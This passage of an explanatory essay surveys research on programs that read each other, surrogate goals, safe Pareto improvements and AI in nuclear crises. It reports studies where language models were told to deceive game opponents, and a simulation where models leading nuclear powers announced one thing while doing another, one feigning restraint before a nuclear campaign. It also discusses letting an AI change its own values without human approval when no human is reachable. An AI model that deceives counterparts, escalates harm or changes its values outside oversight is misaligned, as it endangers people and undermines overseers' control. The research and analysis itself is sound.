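Row could get 3 in ordinary Chicken too, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, letting programs read each other makes a new kind of extortion possible. Without programs, both players would defect and Row could not exploit Column. Now suppose Row's program cooperates 40% of the time with a program that always cooperates with it, and defects against everything else. Column can get 0 by defecting or an average of 0.2 by always cooperating, so it cooperates, and Row averages 2.6. If Column's program cooperates only with this program and defects against all others, Row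 has no reason to change its program either.

Mutual reading thus makes both cooperation and extortion possible, and the theorem can't be used to predict which will occur. Kalai and colleagues recognise that so many equilibria are a problem. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two will probably manage this if they can talk first. But the drivers would each prefer a different contract, so talking would mean bargaining, and either driver could make threats or commit early.

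The theorem also assumes that players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this approach to players with private information, whose devices can be set to disclose it only if the other player's device meets certain terms. In some of its examples, this lets players reach efficient agreements that they could not reach with unconditional disclosure alone.

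### When one side can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a more limited kind of reading, in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do it. In the main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. Alice expects it to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank.

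The company then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the assistant, which costs her $7,000. In one equilibrium, the assistant now cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because Alice would not pay to check an assistant she knew was honest, and the company could then exploit her trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if the only obstacle to cooperation is mistrust of the player who might be simulated, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any equilibrium without simulation.

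Simulation can also harm both players. In another of their examples, two people could start a business worth 100 to each, and the first would protect the profits with a password. If the second can easily simulate the first's choice of password, the second can steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither gets the 100.

In Chicken, the driver who simulates the other is the one at risk. If somebody pays Row to simulate Column, Row always simulates, becomes the flexible driver and gets 1. If simulating instead reduces Row's payoff, there is still an equilibrium in which Row presses without simulating. Row can therefore gain by refusing to simulate, as in a commitment race.

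Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it sees, so their model excludes threats that would leave the simulator worse off if it carried them out. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. A simulator that could commit to punishing what it saw would have more options, including the kind of extortion shown in the table above.

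### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, nearly all of this work was theoretical, because people had to write the programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write them. They asked 12 models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for 88.0% of the programs when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and for 84.2% when they had replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes with programs that involved chance.

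Models have improved a lot since o4-mini came out in 2025, but its results show roughly how accurate a reader has to be. In Chicken, pressing is worthwhile only if the rival is less than 12.5% likely to press. Suppose a driver uses a model to identify rivals that will yield. If the model is wrong about 12% of them, pressing is barely worthwhile. If it is wrong about 15.8%, the driver does better to yield.

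Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy wrote a new program ten times, after seeing the other's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

All three groups generally scored best against opponents from the honest group. The deceptive group tried to exploit its opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponents had behaved. By then the model itself was doing much of the code reading. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

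The researchers also used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle into all honest or all deceptive types. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. The same model, with the same access to its rival's code, can therefore reach quite different equilibria depending on the game and the starting mix.

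Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use language models to rewrite a program repeatedly until it responds well to the rival's code. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players mostly want the same thing. In Chicken, the same method would produce another driver that adapts to its rival.

### Partial transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma

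Rivals usually know something about each other's rules without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. Each program also has a caution level. At 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to its rival being one it would cooperate with. Transparency runs from 0, where the program has no information about its rival, to 1, where it can identify exactly which program it faces.

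The researchers tested eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above. At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but other equilibria had complete cooperation. They then simulated populations in which programs spread if they earned more than average. Every population they started at random ended in complete cooperation. DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

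At lower levels of transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on the programs' code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, although a few cycled.

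These figures depend on an assumption about the open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but each level of caution no longer had a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of transparency make no difference. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the rival. Then, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, the possible outcomes are the same as if the programs could not see each other at all. Transparency matters when a rival can see the parts of a program that determine how it will act.

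### Why Chicken may turn out differently

DUPOC can also play Chicken, with "yield" in place of "cooperate" and "press" in place of "defect". Its code does not use payoffs, so the argument from Löb's theorem still works, and two DUPOC programs both yield. Two CUPOD programs, which seem more trusting, collide. The difference in Chicken is that refusing to give in to a rival that will not yield causes a collision.

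| Program | Against itself or the other program in this table | Against constant defection (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Against constant pressing (Chicken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates or yields | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | −6 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC does better than an unconditional cooperator against defectors, and at least as well against the other opponents in this table. One of the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested is an exception. It cooperates only with programs that would cooperate even with a constant defector, so DUPOC does worse against it than an unconditional cooperator does. If defectors invade a population of DUPOC programs and unconditional cooperators, DUPOC becomes more common relative to the cooperators, which leaves the defectors with fewer programs to exploit. This helps explain why Duclaux and colleagues' populations ended in cooperation.

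In Chicken the advantage reverses. Against the opponents in the table, DUPOC does no better than a program that always yields, and it does much worse against pressers. Any pressers in such a population therefore reduce DUPOC's share relative to the yielders, even though it is DUPOC that limits the pressers' spread.

Suppose a population contains only yielders and DUPOC programs, all earning 2. A program that always presses can spread if more than eight in nine of the others are yielders. The population can then settle at seven yielders to every presser, with both types earning 1.875, as in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. A DUPOC program that appeared then would earn only 1, so it could not spread. If DUPOC programs are common enough at the start, the pressers die out instead.

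A larger set of programs might behave differently, but one of Duclaux and colleagues' theorems applies directly to Chicken. Any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Chicken has two, each worth 3 to one driver and 1 to the other. At any level of transparency, the driver who gets 3 would do worse if both yielded.

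Mistakes in choosing between equilibria also lead to larger losses in Chicken. Suppose Row's program yields only to exact copies of itself, and Column's does the same but has slightly different code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs would defect, and each player would lose 2 compared with mutual cooperation. In Chicken, both would press, and each driver would lose 8 compared with mutual yielding. Each program would carry out its threat even though it had read the other correctly. To prevent this, the programs would need a further provision for clashes between them, such as a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how they play without leaving either owner worse off.

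## Ways to make collisions between commitments less costly

Making a collision between commitments less damaging normally weakens the threat each one poses. A driver who risks only a scratched bumper has little reason to yield. Researchers have proposed several ways for a commitment that opponents can read to keep its bargaining value but do less damage when it collides with another.

### Giving threats a harmless target

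Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes Alice, who fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She makes herself care as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as she does about staying alive. Bob, who wants her money, can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may well pay, because she dreads the sphere, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she is still alive. Preventing the sphere is her surrogate goal, an aim that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent first cared about.

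Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems, because people cannot easily change what they care about. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, reports in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* that Caspar Oesterheld had already proposed it in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center.

In the earlier extortion example, the threatener gains 4 if the threat succeeds and loses 3 by carrying it out. The victim loses 4 by conceding and 10 by being punished. Suppose the victim's AI agent concedes half the time.

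| Target of the threat | Threatener expects | Victim expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim cares about | 0.5 | 7 |
| A surrogate that costs the threatener the same | 0.5 | 2 |

A surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that someone carries out. It does not reduce the number of threats or concessions, and the victim still loses 4 whenever the agent concedes.

### What keeps a threatener indifferent

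Threateners will find the two targets equally attractive if the agent is as likely to concede to either threat and finds both equally believable, and if both threats are equally hard to carry out. Baumann calls such a surrogate "threatener-neutral". If the surrogate threat is easier to carry out, extortion will be worthwhile more often and the agent will face more of it. If it is harder, threateners will go back to the original target. Threateners might also punish agents for adopting a change that made all threats less profitable, and they would aim that punishment at the original goal.

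A threatener who is indifferent between the surrogate and the real target might still pick the real one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center's work posted in April 2026, suggests making the surrogate slightly more attractive. The agent could respond to a surrogate threat that costs the threatener 3 as it would to an ordinary threat that costs slightly more. The threatener would then get the same chance of success at a lower cost by choosing the surrogate.

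Threateners also differ in how much they lose from a threat. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) examines threateners who know better than their victims how much they would lose, for instance in reputation. Suppose that all threateners lose 3 from the original threat, while some lose 2 and others 4 from the surrogate threat. If the agent concedes half the time to either threat, those who lose 4 from the surrogate will keep to the original. To win them over, the agent must concede to surrogate threats more than 56% of the time. Threateners who lose only 2 can then expect about 1.4 from a threat instead of 0.5, which will attract more threateners of this kind.

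A threatener who wants more pressure could also threaten both targets at once. Baumann suggests a surrogate whose badness has no upper limit, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is, so that the threatener can raise the stakes without threatening the original goal. The surrogate should also be rare, or matter only when someone threatens it, so that the agent doesn't waste effort preventing harmless accidents. The second option requires the agent to tell threats from offers of trade, which is hard.

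Bob must also believe that Alice's agent cares about the sphere. Alice would lose nothing if Bob made the sphere, so once he threatens to, she would like to tell the agent privately to ignore him, much as an employer might secretly rewrite a tough negotiator's contract. If Bob suspects this, he will threaten her life instead. Baumann points out that this leaves Alice no worse off than before, because her agent still responds to threats to her life as it always did. The agent also has reasons to undo the change. It might drop the surrogate goal or protect it with another surrogate, so its new goals have to be permanent.

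### Replacing the collision in Chicken

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They consider players who have delegates play a game for them and, by default, tell the delegates to play as well as they can. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a different set of instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the default would have, however the delegates would have played.

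Suppose each driver at the bridge appoints a delegate, who secretly writes down "press" or "yield". The drivers then do as their delegates wrote, unless both wrote "press". In that case, both cars stop short of the bridge and lose an hour, an outcome worth 0 to each driver. The drivers penalise their delegates for this outcome as heavily as for a real collision.

| Delegates choose | Drivers get by default | Drivers get under the agreement |
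|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Row presses | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only Column presses | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Both press | −6, −6 | 0, 0 |

The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they do, neither driver does worse, whatever those choices are. If the delegates play the mixed equilibrium, they clash once in 64 meetings, and each driver's average payoff rises from 1.875 to about 1.97. If Row's delegate would have forced Column's to yield, Row still gets 3.

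The drivers don't have to agree about what their delegates would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that each player may expect to press while the other yields, and then neither will want an ordinary deal, such as tossing a coin for the right to go first, which is worth 2 to each on average. Both can still accept the agreement in the table, since it leaves them no worse off if they are right and 6 better off if they are wrong.

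Requiring improvements to be safe sometimes rules out a good bargain. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the delegates may be equally likely to reach a result worth 4 to one player and 0 to the other, or the reverse, so each player averages 2. Both players could instead get 3 for certain. But whoever would have got 4 would be worse off, so this is not a safe improvement, and no safe improvement does as well on average.

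The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the rival does, and that they play two games in the same way if the payoffs have the same structure. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same desert, and each would lose 3 if both sent an army. The countries tell their delegates to choose only between sending an unarmed leader to claim the desert and not claiming it, and to treat a meeting between the two leaders, which is really worth 1 to each country, as if it were a war. Delegates who found it easier to claim land with a leader than with an army would break the second assumption, even if the incentives were identical.

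Each country must also make its instruction depend on the other's, or its neighbour could invade it while it was unarmed. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can sustain any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least its floor. They also warn that in Chicken, if the reward for pressing is friends' admiration for taking a grave risk, an agreement to stop short of the bridge would remove that reward along with the danger.

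### When delegates press more often

Now suppose the delegates care about what actually happens to the drivers. If the rival presses with probability p, pressing brings 3(1 − p) and yielding brings 2 − p, so in the new mixed equilibrium each delegate presses half the time. They clash in one meeting out of four, and each driver averages 1.5, less than the original 1.875, so replacing the collision with something milder has made both drivers worse off.

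Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by keeping the real payoffs in proportion. If the payoff table keeps its structure, even a delegate who sees through the agreement has no reason to play differently. Payments between the drivers cannot achieve this in Chicken. Every outcome except the collision gives them 4 in total, which is the most available, so they could raise only the payoff for colliding, and that would change the game's structure.

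To solve this, the drivers sell an outside investor a contract before the delegates choose. It pays 16 if both delegates press and nothing otherwise. If both press, the cars cross as if both had yielded, so each driver gets 2 and then pays the investor 8. Both drivers end up with −6, just as in a collision, but the investor receives the 16 that a crash would have destroyed. In the mixed equilibrium the contract is worth 16/64, or 0.25. If the investor pays that much and the drivers split it, each driver averages exactly 2.

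This works like insurance in reverse, since the drivers collect money at the start and pay out if there is a clash. The investor must have no influence over the delegates. The price should also stay secret until the delegates have chosen, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thought a clash was. The drivers must also be able to pay, and two states could hardly pay an investor compensation on the scale of a nuclear war.

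### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to players who choose their own programs and have beliefs about what their rivals will choose. Each program computes its default action. If the defaults would lead to a clash and the rival's program is also designed to renegotiate, each program proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton), two parties who would otherwise fight over territory instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

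The programs may propose different lotteries. One side might insist on odds that match its 70% chance of winning the war, and the other on a fair coin. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how programs can still guarantee each player at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. (An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without hurting someone else.) In Chicken this minimum is 1, the payoff for yielding when the other driver doesn't, so two clashing programs would get at least 1 each instead of −6. They set the guarantee at this level so that a rival who refuses to yield does no better than one who gives in completely.

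Even so, the guarantee makes pressing more tempting. Against a presser, pressing now brings 1, the same as yielding, and against a yielder it still brings 3 instead of 2. If both drivers responded by always pressing, each would get 1 and regret having the guarantee. The result therefore assumes that neither player expects its rival to bargain harder because of the offer. DiGiovanni accepts in the agenda that one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites such exploitation. The paper also assumes that players commit independently and can read each other's programs perfectly.

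### Disclosing secrets on conditions

A lottery based on each side's chance of winning a war requires both sides to know that chance. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 3. There is a 30% probability that A has a secret weapon. A's chance of winning is 80% with the weapon and 40% without it. B makes a single offer.

- If B offers 5, A accepts either way and B keeps 5.
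- If B offers 1, A accepts only if it has no weapon. B averages 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.

B therefore offers 1, and they fight whenever A has the weapon. A could avoid the war by revealing the weapon, but suppose B would then learn to counter it and cut A's chance of winning to 50%. A would then expect only 2 from fighting, so B would offer 2. A does better to keep the weapon secret and fight for an expected 5.

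The commitment devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* could prevent this war. A's device discloses the weapon only if B's device is bound to offer 6 in response and to use the information for nothing else. A then gets 6 instead of 5, and B gets 4 instead of the −1 it would expect from the war. Macé and colleagues think such devices would make it easy to extend their own result to players with private information, though they have not shown this in detail.

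### Choosing an improvement, or refusing one

Two drivers who want to replace the collision with a better outcome still have to agree on that outcome. Row would like a clash to end with Row crossing first, which gives Row 3 and Column 1, and Column would like the reverse. If each insists, the collision stays, so choosing the replacement is itself a game of Chicken. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this difficulty is real, but argue that a player can still gain by agreeing to whichever improvement the other side demands. If Column did this, it would get 1 from a clash instead of −6. In a symmetric game, a coin toss is also an obvious compromise.

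However, if a player is known to accept any improvement, rivals can read that policy too and will ask for the improvement that suits them. The size of this problem varies with the method. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players made improvements available much more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

A party may also do better by refusing to join the agreement. If Row's delegate would press half the time under the agreement and one time in eight without it, Column loses by joining. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two promises that might reassure Column. Under "participation independence", Row demands the same whether or not Column joins. Under "foreknowledge independence", Row also demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that Column would stay out.

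Suppose, for example, that the agreement replaces a collision with a coin toss worth 2. Row expects almost everyone to join, so it decides always to press, against members and non-members alike. This satisfies participation independence, since no rival changes Row's behaviour by joining. But Row would have been more careful if it had expected to meet a non-member, and if it meets one that also presses, both get −6. Foreknowledge independence rules out pressing because of that expectation. It also limits the damage when a rival does not recognise the scheme, since the two sides then play as they would have without it. DiGiovanni reports that researchers have not settled which of the two conditions is necessary.

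Oesterheld has himself pointed out a related gap in the original theory. Instructions that improve on the default need not be better than all the others a player could give. A player who can write any program might prefer one that exploits the less harmful clash, unless the rival can detect this and withdraw.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat that would take money to carry out and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn that money. The researchers wanted a model to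 give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one before they changed anything.

They tried simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt, and they tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. They also tried a procedure with three separate steps:

1. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat.
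3. It responds to the rewritten message in a fresh conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals.

In the last step, the model cannot refuse on the grounds that burning money would not harm its user. A fourth method added fine-tuning to the rewriting step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. A further test used 1,216 scenarios without surrogate threats to check whether the models now gave too much weight to preventing money from being burned. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, fine-tuning by about 9%, and the simple prompt by more than 10% when the models could not reason in writing first.

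These were old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. Some had tended never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to correct both habits. Nobody played the threatener, so it is still unknown whether a real threatener would switch to burning money.

### Keeping the option open

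DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. The reason to work on them now, according to the agenda, is that AI systems or their developers may rule them out too early, for instance by rushing into incompatible commitments. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, study when agents would want to join an improvement, and work out which parts of this research AI systems can do reliably. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

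The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how much to demand has something to lose if bargaining fails. If the demands are set first, an owner who expects any harm to fall on the surrogate goal can make them recklessly high.

A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval, and a war might leave nobody to give that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any human.

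## Automated retaliation and AI models in military crises

The Soviet Union built a system for a nuclear war that might leave nobody alive to order a reply. It was called Perimeter, with the nickname Dead Hand, and somebody had to switch it on before it did anything. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked from then on:

1. Sensors watched for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
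2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too. It then passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was therefore automatic in settling who could launch, but not in settling whether to launch. Russia may still operate it in some form.

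Perimeter waited for explosions, so it was safe from one common kind of mistake, a false alarm about incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the warning was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors, who might have retaliated at once.

### Keeping a deterrent secret

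The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. The secrecy is puzzling because a secret system, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, cannot deter anyone.

One possible explanation is that Perimeter was useful to Soviet leaders even if no American had heard of it, because a leader who trusted it could wait for better evidence of an attack. Suppose that launching on a false warning means a loss of 100, and that waiting through a real attack means an extra loss of 30 because the attack would destroy the means of retaliation. If the warning is real with probability p, launching is better only if 30p is greater than 100(1 − p), which requires p to be above 77%. If Perimeter makes retaliation likely even after the leader's death, and so cuts the extra loss from 30 to 5, the leader should launch only if p is above 95%.

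This would explain why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, but not why it kept the system secret. An American government that knew of the system would have had less hope of winning a war by killing the Soviet leadership, and less reason to fear a hasty Soviet launch. Perhaps Soviet planners worried that an enemy who knew the three steps could interfere with them, for example by attacking the bunker or faking a signal from Moscow. If so, they gave up some deterrence to make the rule harder to exploit.

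### The case for an American version

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system. They note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needs one too. Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones shorten the warning of an attack, so a first strike might cripple the American command system before a president could respond. In their view, an automated system based on AI would make retaliation more certain and a first strike less tempting.

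Nearly all scholars who write on the subject disagree, including some who favour other uses of AI in nuclear forces. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, for example, think AI could help find weaknesses in a country's own command system and verify arms control agreements, but they want a human to make every decision to use a nuclear weapon.

Schwartz and Horowitz collect several objections to automation. One is that there is little real data on nuclear war to train a system on. Another is that programs reflect their makers' assumptions. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it mainly information that confirmed existing fears. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

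Speed is another danger. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. A city destroyed by automated retaliation would not recover as the market did. Enemies could also hack the system. In one set of war games, some groups could use a cyberattack against their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

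Whether the United States needs such a system depends mainly on how likely it would be to retaliate without one. In the earlier example, a one-in-six chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker with 20 to lose. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% would deter almost no additional attackers, but it would make every false alarm more dangerous. American missile submarines are hard to find at sea, so many weapons would survive a strike on Washington, although someone would still have to order their use. Speakers on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. They also consider whether AI could make submarines easy to find, which would weaken the American position.

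### Threatening Britain over Estonia

An aggressor could use the same technology to protect a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, in 2030. President Putin then warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. The researchers used three versions of the warning:

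- **Ambiguous:** Putin says that Russia's early-warning systems could detect such an attack, but does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, with a human in charge:** Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack. Putin controls the decision.
- **Explicit and automated:** Russia makes the same threat, but its AI systems will launch the weapon automatically if they detect an attack.

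In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

The journal article concentrates on the difference between the two explicit threats.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
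| Nuclear use seems likelier if NATO attacks | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| More willingness to back down | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, support for attacking falls by about 9 points |
| Nuclear use by mistake seems likelier | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed attacking the Russian forces, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other explicit threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported an attack. The second study used weaker wording that left out a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This may be why the effect on backing down was no longer clear.

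In their earlier working paper, Schwartz and Horowitz report that 35% of the first group thought a nuclear attack more likely than not after the ambiguous warning, and 56% after an explicit one. Support for attacking the Russian forces fell from 54% to 45%. The explicit threats also increased fear of Russia and support for defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly increase that fear or support for spending any further. An aggressor who makes an explicit nuclear threat may therefore face a better-armed opponent later, whether or not a machine controls the launch. The researchers did not ask the MPs about general fear of Russia or military spending.

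The studies give conflicting evidence on whether automation makes people back down by making threats more credible, as the usual account holds. The second public sample found the automated threat more credible but was not clearly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down but did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could reason with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat gave them a better excuse to retreat. Some of the difference could be chance, since the sample included only 117 MPs.

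The answers about mistakes suggest a further problem with such a threat. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes punishment less likely. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO attacked, but it raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more if NATO did *not* attack. Automation therefore did not make complying look safer relative to attacking. Among the MPs, the gap between the two risks was 12.2 points when Putin controlled the decision and 10.9 when a machine did.

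Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could also push a target to give in. This makes sense if giving in would persuade Russia to switch the machine off, but Putin made no such promise in the scenario. If the machine would stay on anyway, fear of accidents is a reason to disable it or to prepare for war.

All these results concern beliefs about a hypothetical threat. Participants faced no real attack, and the scenario assured them that the system existed and was running. A real government would have to find this out for itself, and would wonder whether Putin could still override the system. Russia could demonstrate it in a test, but that would not prove that it would stay switched on in a crisis. The experiments therefore show roughly how much an automated threat might gain if its target were already convinced.

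### Language models as national leaders

Schwartz and Horowitz asked how people would react to a machine's threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead imaginary nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six of these games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

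In every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. The two sides chose at the same time. Their options ran from complete surrender through conventional attacks and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne could then compare what each model had announced with what it did.

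Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time when it took mild actions. When it took more aggressive actions, it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's signals matched its actions only about half the time.

GPT-5.2 was restrained and fairly reliable in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Its rivals believed its signals, expected it to hold back, and took advantage. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini was predicting a conventional attack at the time, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not acting on its signals.

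GPT-5.2's rivals could not read its decision rule, so they had to predict its behavior from its record. That record showed how it behaved with time to spare, but not what it would do on the last turn before certain defeat. Someone with a copy of the model could have tested that in advance.

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which he could observe the rival's response, and the rival de-escalated after only 25% of them. The figure was 18% for actions that reached the level of battlefield nuclear use. Payne reports that rivals typically escalated in return, though the remaining cases may include some in which they held steady. No model ever made a concession, and the mildest action any of them chose was to return to its starting position.

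Part of the reason may be the game's rules. In each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. A player that backed down after a nuclear threat therefore lost territory automatically. Real crises have no such rule, and real governments have citizens who would die in a nuclear war.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the action would be replaced with a more extreme one, and the rival was not told. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and an accident raised it to all-out war.

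### When both sides are credible

Payne reports that when Claude played a copy of itself, each rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. He calls this a "credibility trap", in which leaders' trust in each other's threats speeds up a conflict instead of making them careful.

Actual nuclear use probably came one turn later than Payne says, which makes little difference. Payne's count seems to include nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, because it has the two copies of GPT-5.2 going nuclear on turn 6, although neither ever went beyond signalling. One of the Claude copies noted on turn 5 that both sides had begun nuclear signalling, and then chose a large nuclear campaign.

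| Model playing its copy | Credibility of each side | First nuclear-level turn | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The three games do not show that credibility causes escalation. GPT-5.2 and its copy were also highly credible, and they spent 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. A reputation for doing what one announces can lead to either result, depending on what one announces. The scenarios also differed. The Claude copies played a rising and a declining power, and according to its instructions, the rising one might not get its opportunity again. The GPT-5.2 copies played out a dispute over an alliance.

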